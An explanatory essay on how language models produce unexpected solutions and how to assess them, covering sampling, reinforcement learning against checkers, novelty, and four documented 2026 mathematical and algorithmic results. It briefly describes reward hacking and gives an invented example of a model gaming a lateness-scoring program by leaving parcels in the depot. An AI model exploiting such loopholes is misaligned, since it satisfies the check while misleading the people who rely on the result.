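# Unexpected solutions from language models: why they arise and how to assess them

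## What makes a model's solution new and unexpected

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, which people use to work on problems in mathematics, programming and the sciences. Occasionally a model returns an unexpected solution, meaning one that uses a working method, or reaches an answer, that informed people had not tried or had thought unlikely. Other outputs look just as striking but are wrong, are already known, or answer a different question. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the model produced the text and some care in using the word "new".

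### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" gets 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. The program adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

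Two runs on the same question therefore soon diverge. If one run samples the word "all" and the other samples "your", the model computes every later probability from different text, and in long reasoning an early sample can determine whether the argument is algebraic or geometric. This is why people ask a model a hard question many times. Researchers use "pass@k" for the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

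A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how often the program draws a token other than the most likely one. The program divides each token's score u by τ, so the token's probability is e^(u/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. At τ = 1 the four words have the probabilities above. At τ = 0.5 "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02, while at τ = 10 all four lie between 0.23 and 0.27. Always taking the most likely token produces the same text every time, and Jurafsky and Martin describe that text as generic and often repetitive. Plain random sampling produces weird sentences because, although each odd token is rare, there are so many that one is drawn fairly often. An unlikely token can lead to an approach that most attempts miss, but it can also lead to a mistake in the argument.

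The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm goes through a large body of text. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on the later stages of training puts its size at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. At each position, the algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, which is about 0.8 for a probability of 0.44 and about 2.5 for 0.08. A model can learn a good deal of arithmetic and history this way, because predicting the end of a sentence like "The square root of 4 is" requires such knowledge. But the penalty measures agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true. Developers then usually train the model on sample requests with good responses, and on pairs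 of responses of which people preferred one, so up to this point the model is trained to match what people write or like to read.

### Training against a checker

A further stage of training replaces that standard with a checker, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as a program, a suite of tests, an experiment or a human referee. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic checker, and *ReSyn* (2026) describes the simplest form of the training cycle. The training program picks a question and samples a group of attempts from the model. The checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and the others less likely, and moves on to the next question.

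*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the company DeepSeek, describes a well-known use of the method. For mathematics, the checker compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming, it ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The training program sampled 16 attempts per question and weighted each by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring a second reward for formatting, a single success among the 16 gets a weight of nearly 4, while each of 12 successes gets less than 0.6. A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 attempts fail, none is reinforced, because none did better than the rest.

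DeepSeek's researchers placed no constraint on the reasoning that led to the answer, because they hypothesized that a model which imitates human examples can get no better than the examples and will never explore "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". During training, the model's average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that the method produces right answers, but the score does not measure whether the reasoning behind them was new.

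A checker's most serious mistake is to accept a wrong output, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that many practical checks test only necessary conditions. An output that fails is probably wrong, but one that passes may still have faults that nobody thought to test for. Training makes whatever passes more likely, including any loophole, meaning a way to satisfy the checker without doing what the person wanted. When this happens in training, researchers call it reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts it as the only way training against a fixed checker can fail, but it can take many forms because a test suite covers only what its writers foresaw.

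### Agents and proof assistants

Many recent results come from agents, which Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model outputs a command, for instance to run a program or search the web. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent can repeat this loop many times before anyone looks at its work. Whoever judges the final answer should therefore ask which tools the agent had. It may have found the solution in someone else's paper if it had web access, or fitted its answer to the tests if it had access to them.

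A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Lean is currently the best known. De Moura, Kong and colleagues, who introduced Lean, write that such systems require every inference and calculation step to be justified all the way down to basic axioms. Ordinary mathematics is much looser, so a person or model first has to translate it into the assistant's language, a task called formalisation. The translation can be wrong even when the proof is valid. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean can check the proof, but a person has to check that the statement means what was intended.

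### New to whom

Researchers on language models still use a distinction drawn by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who generated it, however many people had it before. It is historically creative if, in addition, no one has had it before. In a 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, she qualified the historical kind with "so far as we know", so a claim that an idea is historically creative depends on having looked for earlier examples and found none.

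A language model's solution may be new to the user, to the model's training data, or to the world. Newness to the user mostly reflects what the user has read. Newness to the training data is the nearest counterpart to Boden's "new to the person who generated it", and it helps show whether the model recalled the solution or put it together. Suppose a developer stopped collecting training text in January, a journal published a theorem in March, and the model proves the theorem in June without web access. The proof is new to the training data but not to the world.

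*Creative Priming* (2026) argues that the last two are converging, since models absorb ever more of what people have written. That trend is plausible, but a gap remains. *CreativeBench* (2026), a test of machine creativity, notes that training data are fixed at some date and miss the latest developments. The test therefore leaves historical novelty aside and measures how far a solution is from the model's own usual output. A high score means that the solution is unusual for that model, but doesn't show that it is a discovery.

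A solution can be new without being unexpected. The product of two forty-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied is new, but it surprises no one. Boden distinguished several sorts of surprise. An idea may be improbable, like an outsider winning a horse race. It may fit a familiar way of thinking without anyone having noticed that it did. Or it may have seemed impossible, as a ring-shaped molecule did to chemists who took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. The best-known example from a machine is AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game of Go against Lee Sedol. Google estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. AlphaGo is not a language model; Google DeepMind built it from search and two neural networks, one to choose moves and one to predict the winner.

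### Five things that look alike

Surprise depends on what the reader expected, and five quite different outputs can cause it. The examples here are invented.

The first kind of unexpected solution is a correct answer that contradicts what experts believe. Suppose specialists are confident that an inequality holds for all whole numbers because they have tested it up to a billion. A model then returns a fourteen-digit number for which the inequality fails, and a short program confirms the failure.

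Sometimes only the method is unexpected, because the model has applied a known technique to a known problem for the first time. For example, an archivist wants to put several hundred undated letters in chronological order. The model uses a technique from genetics for ordering genes along a chromosome, treating letters that mention many of the same people as neighbours.

A loophole can look as clever as a real solution. For example, a delivery firm might ask a model for a timetable with as few late parcels as possible, and score it with a program that counts a parcel as late if it arrives after six o'clock. The model's timetable leaves the parcels that are hard to deliver on time in the depot, and gets a perfect score because parcels that never arrive aren't counted as late.

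Another case is rediscovery, in which the model produces a correct result that someone has already published. For example, a chemist asks how to stop a dye from fading, and the model suggests adding a certain salt. It works, and none of the chemist's colleagues has heard of the method, but a textile journal published it in 1961.

Finally, the solution may simply be wrong. For example, a model might write a two-page proof of a statement that specialists have tried to prove for decades, but divide by a quantity that is zero in exactly the difficult case. People call it a hallucination when a model presents a false statement as true, whether that statement is an invented reference or a bad step in a proof.

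| | Does it answer the question? | Is it correct? | Is it new to the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer contrary to belief | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Known tool in a new place | Yes | Yes | The use is, the tool is not |
| Loophole | No | It passes the check | Sometimes |
| Rediscovery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain error | It may seem to | No | Often |

A false proof is often absent from the literature because it is false, so an assessor who looks only for novelty will rate some errors highly. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) states more generally that novelty and value are separate requirements, and that novelty without value is arbitrary or incoherent. One solution can also combine several of these kinds. A known tool used in a new place may lead to an answer that contradicts expert belief, and a long argument may contain both a real idea and a plain error.

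### The order of the questions

An assessor starts by asking how often similar results from similar models on similar problems are correct. This base rate is available before anyone reads the output, and it determines how much evidence the output needs. The assessor then checks, in order, whether the output answers the question the person asked, whether it is correct, and whether it is new. The last step is to consider what anyone can do with the output, such as publish it, build on it, or put it into a product.

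Comparing a theorem's statement with the original question comes first because it may take an hour, while checking the proof may take a month, and that month is wasted if the theorem is about something else. Novelty comes after correctness because a wrong result isn't worth publishing even if it is new.

The order can change when one check takes much less effort than another. Suppose an output must pass two checks, whose results are independent. Check 1 takes effort c₁ and rejects a share r₁ of outputs, and check 2 takes effort c₂ and rejects a share r₂. Starting with check 1 takes c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ on average, and starting with check 2 takes c₂ + (1 − r₂)c₁. The first sum is smaller when c₁/r₁ is less than c₂/r₂, so it is better to start with the check that takes less effort per rejected output.

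Suppose a literature search for a proposed new material takes two hours and finds that three proposals in ten are already known, while the laboratory test takes 400 hours and eight in ten fail it. Searching first takes 282 hours on average and testing first slightly more than 400, so it is faster to check novelty before correctness. For the fourteen-digit number, it is faster to check correctness first, because a computer can confirm the failure in seconds and a literature search would take an afternoon. Whether to check novelty at all depends on the assessor's purpose. A chemist who only wants a dye that does not fade can skip that check, because a recipe from 1961 would be just as useful as a new one.

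## Documented cases and what was unexpected in each

Four results from 2026 are good examples of unexpected solutions because the literature records what specialists had believed or achieved beforehand. Two come from pure mathematics and two from the theory of algorithms. In each, a language model found the main idea and people then reworked the argument. The unit distance result is the best documented, because nine mathematicians published their views on it and explained why people had missed it.

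### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

Erdős got more pairs out of the same grid by choosing a longer distance and then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. A step of a units across and b units up has length √(a² + b²), so the number of steps of a given length is the number of ways to write its square as a sum of two squares, counting both orders and all signs. For example, 25 is 0² + 5² and 3² + 4², which gives 12 steps of length 5: four along the axes, such as (5, 0), and eight slanted ones, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3). The number 65 is 1² + 8² and 4²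 + 7², which gives 16 steps of length √65. In a large grid, nearly every point has 16 partners at that distance, giving nearly 8n pairs.

The number of steps depends on prime factors. The prime factors of 65 are 5 and 13, which both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying 65 by another such prime, 17, gives 1,105 and 32 steps, and each new prime of this sort doubles the number of steps again. But the steps also get longer, so the grid has to be larger before most points have all their partners. With the best balance between the two effects, Erdős obtained n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, c/log log n shrinks towards zero.

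He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the largest possible number of pairs is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. A construction that gave n^1.001 pairs for arbitrarily large n would disprove the conjecture. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984 that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3). Neither bound improved much for decades. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) contrasts this with the extensive progress on the related problem of how few different distances n points can have.

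Most specialists believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and they had some evidence for it. Other researchers had proved that it holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. OpenAI (2026) mentioned this evidence in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, its May 20 announcement that the conjecture was false. The company had given a collection of Erdős's problems to an internal general-purpose model not trained specially for mathematics. For this problem, the model produced a proof that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances.

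### How the construction works

The proof generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers the Gaussian integers. In the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). The two factors in each pair are mirror images and have the same length. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number of length √65. For instance, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i. Each additional prime that splits adds another choice between two factors, which doubles the number of steps.

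The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system of numbers made by adding roots of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. Here the degree is 2, because a and b specify the number a + bi. Erdős kept the field fixed and used more and more primes, and the natural way to generalise his construction is to do the same in another field. The model's proof instead keeps the primes fixed and lets the degree of the field grow without limit. In a field of high degree, a single ordinary prime can split into many factors, so a few primes give a number of choices that grows exponentially with the degree.

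A large class number or a large discriminant makes this harder. The class number measures how far a field departs from unique factorisation. If it is large, many combinations of prime factors do not correspond to any number in the field. The discriminant measures how thinly the field's integers are spread out. The construction needs an infinite sequence of fields in which both stay small relative to the degree while the chosen primes keep splitting. Algebraic number theorists already had such sequences. Golod and Shafarevich had built infinite "towers" of fields with well-controlled discriminants, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split in them.

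The integers of a high-degree field form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. The last step of the proof projects the lattice points inside a bounded region onto a plane. It uses fields in which a number that has length 1 in one such projection has length 1 in all of them. A step of length 1 in the plane is therefore also short in the full space, so enough of the points in the region stay inside it after such a step.

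Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, reports that at OpenAI, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. They also asked Daniel Litt, who knew the theory of these towers, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Litt, Sawin and seven others then published a shorter version with commentary, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The model's proof used several primes at once. After reading it, Sawin noticed that one prime is enough, and the shorter version uses the prime 101.

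That version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. The excess over 1, δ, is so small that n^δ does not reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10^36 digits. The result still refutes the conjecture, because the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit. Sawin sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014114, in a paper about as long as OpenAI's original. The true exponent could still be anywhere between that and 4/3.

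### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, listed four things a mathematician would have needed to do to find the disproof. They had to spend significant time on the problem and seriously try to disprove a statement that Erdős repeatedly said he believed. They also had to think it worthwhile to generalise the grid to other number fields, and know enough class field theory, the branch of algebra behind the towers, to see that suitable fields exist. Many people met the first condition, and Noga Alon wrote that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But Timothy Gowers, who had thought about it a little, wrote that disproving it had never occurred to him.

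Sawin explained why even someone who met the first three conditions might have given up. Suppose they fix a field and use all the suitable primes up to some limit X. There are roughly X/(2 log X) such primes, each offers a choice between two factors, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with X. In terms of n, this gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, the same form as Erdős's bound. The main term is the same for every field, so a mathematician could try one field after another, get the old bound each time, and find no sign that a sequence of fields of growing degree would do better. This is the most specific of the explanations offered, because Sawin identifies a calculation that looks like evidence against the right idea.

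Jacob Tsimerman had come close. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had thought of letting the degree increase, which he called "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out and takes a long time to explore, because one has to choose the size of the primes, the size of the region and the amount of splitting at the same time. He thought models may have an advantage here because they can explore such problems for longer without being overwhelmed, though he added that this is not yet reliably true.

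OpenAI also published part of the model's chain of thought, the text it generated while working on the problem. In one passage that Alon and colleagues quote, the model wrote that the best point sets can always be taken to have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of enormous degree, and that this degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar read the published text and found that most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample, using ideas from many parts of mathematics that the model dropped fairly quickly. Once the model reached the crucial idea, it worked through the proof methodically. Shankar took this as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, and a predisposition to attempt constructions. But OpenAI describes the text as abridged, so the share spent on counterexamples may partly reflect what the company cut.

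Melanie Matchett Wood's conclusion was more modest. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as long on it as they later spent on the model's proof. Without that proof, though, nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. Her claim can't be tested directly, but a later experiment lends it some support. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that runs many copies of Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro and carries partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After OpenAI's announcement, the system worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access and produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. The people who ran it already knew that a counterexample existed, unlike Erdős's readers. Still, the result suggests that more than one model could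 find the idea.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The primes form such a set, and so do 4, 6 and 9. Erdős measured a primitive set by adding up 1/(a log a) over all its members a. For the primes the sum is about 1.637, and Jared Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set has a larger sum. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Lichtman had tried to prove this too, but had only got the limit down to about 1.399. Everyone expected the conjecture to be true, so only the method of proof could be surprising.

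In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which anyone could use with a paid subscription. He entered a single prompt, and he told Scientific American that he hadn't known what the problem was (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). He sent the output to Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it might be important and told experts.

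The proof depends on chains of divisors, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number in a chain divides all the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. If the chain is random, the probabilities that it passes through each member of a primitive set must therefore add up to at most 1. So a random chain that passes through each number a with a probability of about 1/(a log a) would prove the conjecture.

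Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* that earlier papers had in effect used such a chain without describing it that way. The chain in those papers always divides by the largest prime factor, so from 12 it goes to 4, 2 and 1. This favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, and the bias makes the resulting bound too large. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof in effect picks the divisor at random, with weights from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes that equals log p at every power of a prime p and 0 at all other numbers. The chain divides n by each divisor q with a probability equal to the function's value at q divided by log n. From 12 it therefore divides by 3 with probability 0.44, and by 2 or by 4 with probability 0.28 each. A chain of this sort, run in reverse from 1 upwards, passes through each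 number with almost exactly the required probability, and the bias disappears.

Number theorists knew the von Mangoldt function well, and the idea of bounding primitive sets with random chains was also old. Terence Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and so took "a slight wrong turn at move one". In the same article, Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. Lichtman, Tao, Price, Barreto and four others wrote up the method, and the company Math Inc. formalised a version of the proof in Lean. The method also settled several other conjectures about primitive sets, including problem 1217 on Bloom's list. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), on his blog *What's new*, Tao observed that generating and verifying the proof had been extremely fast, while digesting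 it was still slow and required expert attention.

The published summary of the model's reasoning does not explain where the idea came from. A commenter in the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* pointed out that the von Mangoldt function never appears in it. The commenter also suspected survivor bias, since people were running models thousands of times on Erdős's problems and reporting mostly the successes. The firm Arb Research then supplied ten more runs of the same model on this problem, with a request not to search the internet. Eight ended in a claimed proof and two in a judgement that the conjecture was plausible. Nearly all used a random chain of divisors, though none singled out the von Mangoldt process. Alexeev and colleagues refer to several of these outputs as proofs, so at least some were sound. Asking the model not to search is a weaker safeguard than disabling its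 connection, and the original proof was already public. Even so, the runs suggest that the first success was not just luck and that the problem had been easier than its history implied.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the classical methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had sped up both only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Specialists in algorithms therefore hypothesized that no algorithm could bring the exponents below 2 and 3, respectively. These beliefs were stronger than an ordinary conjecture because the specialists built a theory on them.

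Researchers used these hypotheses to explain why other problems were hard. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a way to solve A quickly if one can solve B quickly, so if A is hard, B must be too. Researchers used reductions to link 3SUM and shortest paths to many problems about networks, geometry and text. Nobody had managed to speed up any of these problems, and each failure seemed to be further evidence that the others were hard.

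In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their algorithms take on the order of n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). They credit the discovery to Anthropic's model Claude, which also verified the main results in Lean. They worked to understand the algorithm, then simplified, strengthened and extended it, and they take full responsibility for the paper.

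Known reductions turn both problems into a question about tables of numbers. One table has N rows and D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. Their matrix product has N² entries, but the reductions need only some of them, say N²/√D. Each entry takes about D multiplications, so computing the needed ones separately takes about N²√D operations. Fast matrix multiplication can produce the whole product in slightly more than N² operations, but most of those operations compute entries that aren't needed. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 operations, fewer than one for each entry of the full product.

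It does this by trimming an algorithm that Coppersmith published in 1982, which rests on an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Coppersmith's algorithm breaks a large product into a branching tree of smaller ones. The new version skips every branch that doesn't contribute to any wanted entry. This saves little unless the wanted entries share most of their branches, which they do with Schönhage's identity but not with most others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches with other identities, including a later and better-known one by Coppersmith and Winograd, without success. So people who were well placed to carry out the general idea had already thought of it, but they lacked the right old identity to combine it with.

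Many people trusted the hypotheses because matrix multiplication seemed to help only when one wants a whole table of answers, and these problems ask for a scattered few. Researchers had also proved that no fast algorithm exists under certain restrictions on what an algorithm may do. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list some signs that the hypotheses might be false. For example, researchers already knew that 3SUM needs only slightly more than n comparisons of a certain kind, not counting the work of choosing them. No such result exists for the satisfiability problem, which is a question about logical formulas. The field's other main hypothesis is based on that problem and has not been disproved.

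The gain is negligible in practice. With a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², and this notation hides constant factors that the paper calls "enormous". The result matters because the reductions that researchers had proved to show that problems were hard can now yield faster algorithms. A reduction from A to B turns a fast algorithm for B into one for A. Many of the linked problems therefore got faster algorithms at once, while others only lost the main evidence that they were hard. It is now open, for instance, whether one can find three points on a common line among n points in substantially fewer than n² steps.

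### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The standard school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting large matrices into four blocks each, applying his method to the blocks, and repeating it inside each block lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Researchers write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. ω is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries.

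*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives the previous record for ω as 2.371339, which came from a technique called the laser method. Researchers often worked out what would follow if ω were 2, the lowest possible value. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for example, repeatedly state what older algorithms would achieve "if ω = 2".

In October OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, along with a second bound of 2.258. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication, which is much easier than matrix multiplication. The product of two polynomials with p coefficients each has 2p − 1 coefficients, and one can find them with 2p − 1 multiplications by evaluating both polynomials at 2p − 1 points. According to *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's proof combines ways of extracting simpler calculations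 from polynomial multiplication with a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s, which compares what different calculations are worth when one repeats them many times.

The proof showed that fast methods exist without constructing them. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit identity in Strassen's style. It multiplies matrices divided into a v-by-v grid of blocks using r block multiplications, and the exponent, log_v r, can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4. An exponent of 9/4 would mean 512 block multiplications for a 16-by-16 grid, where the school method needs 4,096.

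Other researchers checked the bound by proving it again in different ways. OpenAI had stated it for complex numbers. Doğan and colleagues proved it over every field, meaning any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extends the result to calculations with whole numbers only. A new proof is stronger evidence than rereading the original proof, since a reader may overlook the same gap twice. The new proofs use OpenAI's polynomial identities, so they are not fully independent, but the identities are explicit and easy to test.

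OpenAI's result stands out because it lowered the record by about 0.12 and did so with polynomial multiplication instead of the laser method. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* also shows that no combination of the ingredients in its proof can give a better bound.

The bound of 9/4 is for square matrices. For thinner matrices, the bounds in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* imply that one can multiply an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix in roughly n² operations. Earlier methods were this fast only up to a width of about n^0.321.

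### Unexpected answers, tools and simplicity

In two of the four cases, the answer itself was unexpected. Erdős's conjecture was false, and so were the two hypotheses about running times. The answer to Problem 1196 was the one its authors had predicted, but the proof required surprisingly little. The unit distance proof used the most unexpected tool, class field theory, which few people who work on points in the plane know. The matrix result used polynomial multiplication in a new way, and the 3SUM algorithm used an identity that had been in its own field's literature for 45 years.

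In his remarks on the unit distance proof, Litt suggested two reasons why a well-known problem may have a short solution that nobody has found. The people working on it may have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or the solution may need ideas from an area that most of them don't know. Both reasons apply to unit distances, but only the first applies to problem 1196, because every specialist in primitive sets knew the von Mangoldt function. Neither fits the 3SUM result perfectly. Belief in the hypotheses was strong, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams had still tried to trim matrix multiplication algorithms in much the same way, and they knew the relevant literature as well as anyone. They had missed one particular combination among many, most of which fail.

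All four solutions drew on published work and were in fields where a proof is enough to establish a result. Specialists could therefore accept a result within days or weeks even if it contradicted their expectations, and they did not have to trust the model or know how it had arrived at the idea.

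## How a model goes beyond the examples it was trained on

A language model can do better than the best of the people who wrote its training text, even though pretraining teaches it to match that text, including the mistakes. There are several ways this can happen. Controlled experiments on small models support some of them, while the evidence for others is mostly anecdotal.

### Averaging out errors

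Suppose three chess players face the same three positions. Each blunders in a different position and plays the best move in the other two, so all three score 2 out of 3. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 2/3 in every position and the blunder 1/3. At a temperature (τ) of 1, it also scores 2 out of 3 on average. At τ = 0.5, the probability of the best move rises to 0.8, and at τ = 0.25 to 0.94. Close to τ = 0, the model plays the best move in all three positions and outscores every player it learned from.

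A low temperature works like a majority vote, which helps only if the players make different mistakes. If two of them make the same blunder in the same position and the third makes a mistake in a different position, the model averages 2 out of 3 at every temperature.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chess models can outplay the people they learn from. The researchers trained small models on Lichess games by players rated below a cutoff, giving them the moves and results but no ratings or rules. At a temperature near zero, where the choice of move works like a majority vote among those players, the models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. The model with a cutoff of 1500 did not outplay its sources. The researchers think this is because the moves in its training games were less varied, and a vote cancels fewer individual errors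 when the players are similar.

In later experiments, described in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because about 20 experts agreed on each right answer while the other 80 scattered over many wrong ones. Real people often share misconceptions, so the researchers also tried experts who wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough of these experts, the model was nearly perfect even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

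The same condition applies when models pool their answers. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had groups of models discuss questions before answering. Discussion helped mixed groups, but not groups made up of copies of one model.

This is good evidence that imitation can produce a model more accurate than any of its sources. But a majority vote returns the most popular answer, so it can't explain how a model produces an idea that nobody had. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect is not evidence that models can find solutions that human experts can't. The effect may still help models find such solutions indirectly, because even an unusual proof consists mostly of ordinary steps that have to be right.

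### Combining known parts

A model can also answer a question that none of its sources could answer. For example, one source might give a person's country of birth and another that country's currency. Abreu and colleagues tested questions that combined facts in this way, where no simulated expert had both facts. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, but it answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly. It also did better when its training data included more examples of combined facts.

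The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring ideas. Three of these ideas can be chosen in 3,353,896 ways, or about 200 for every paper, so most combinations are untried even in a heavily studied field. Most are presumably also useless, and the difficulty is finding the few that work.

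One approach is to ask the model for analogies. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had a model list the objects in a research problem and the relations between them, then find a distant field with the same relations and search it for a solution. One problem was to predict the properties of short strands of DNA or RNA, in which the effect of a pattern depends on its position. The model compared this to chess, where a piece's value depends on its square, and proposed the tables that chess programs use to value pieces by position. The tables improved a simple statistical model in 11 of 12 tests.

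The researchers tried the method with three models on 50 biomedical problems. They also used one of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check up to ten related papers for each solution and judge whether anyone had already applied it to that problem. It rated 50% to 69% of the solutions from analogies as novel, depending on the model that generated them. The figure was 22% to 38% when the researchers simply asked for solutions from other fields, and 2% to 9% when they asked for any solution.

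These ratings are a rough guide at best. On a separate set of ideas that experts had scored, the judging model matched the experts' median score about 60% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed with each other only 57% of the time. The solutions from analogies were more novel, but human annotators considered 67% of them reasonable, compared with 86% of those from the simpler prompt about other fields. The researchers chose to implement the chess example and three other solutions because they looked promising, so the chess example's success does not show how often such analogies work.

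### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not train a model to imitate anyone, so it could in principle lead to methods that no person has used. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

The disagreement comes from how the update works. The training program makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely, but it can only do this for attempts the model has made. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is about one in 60,000. Probabilities also have to add up to 1, so when a common successful approach becomes more likely, rarer approaches become less likely, including some that would have solved other problems.

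Suppose a base model, the model before this training, solves one problem in 40% of attempts and another in 1%. Training changes these rates to 95% and zero, which raises the average success rate per attempt from 20.5% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

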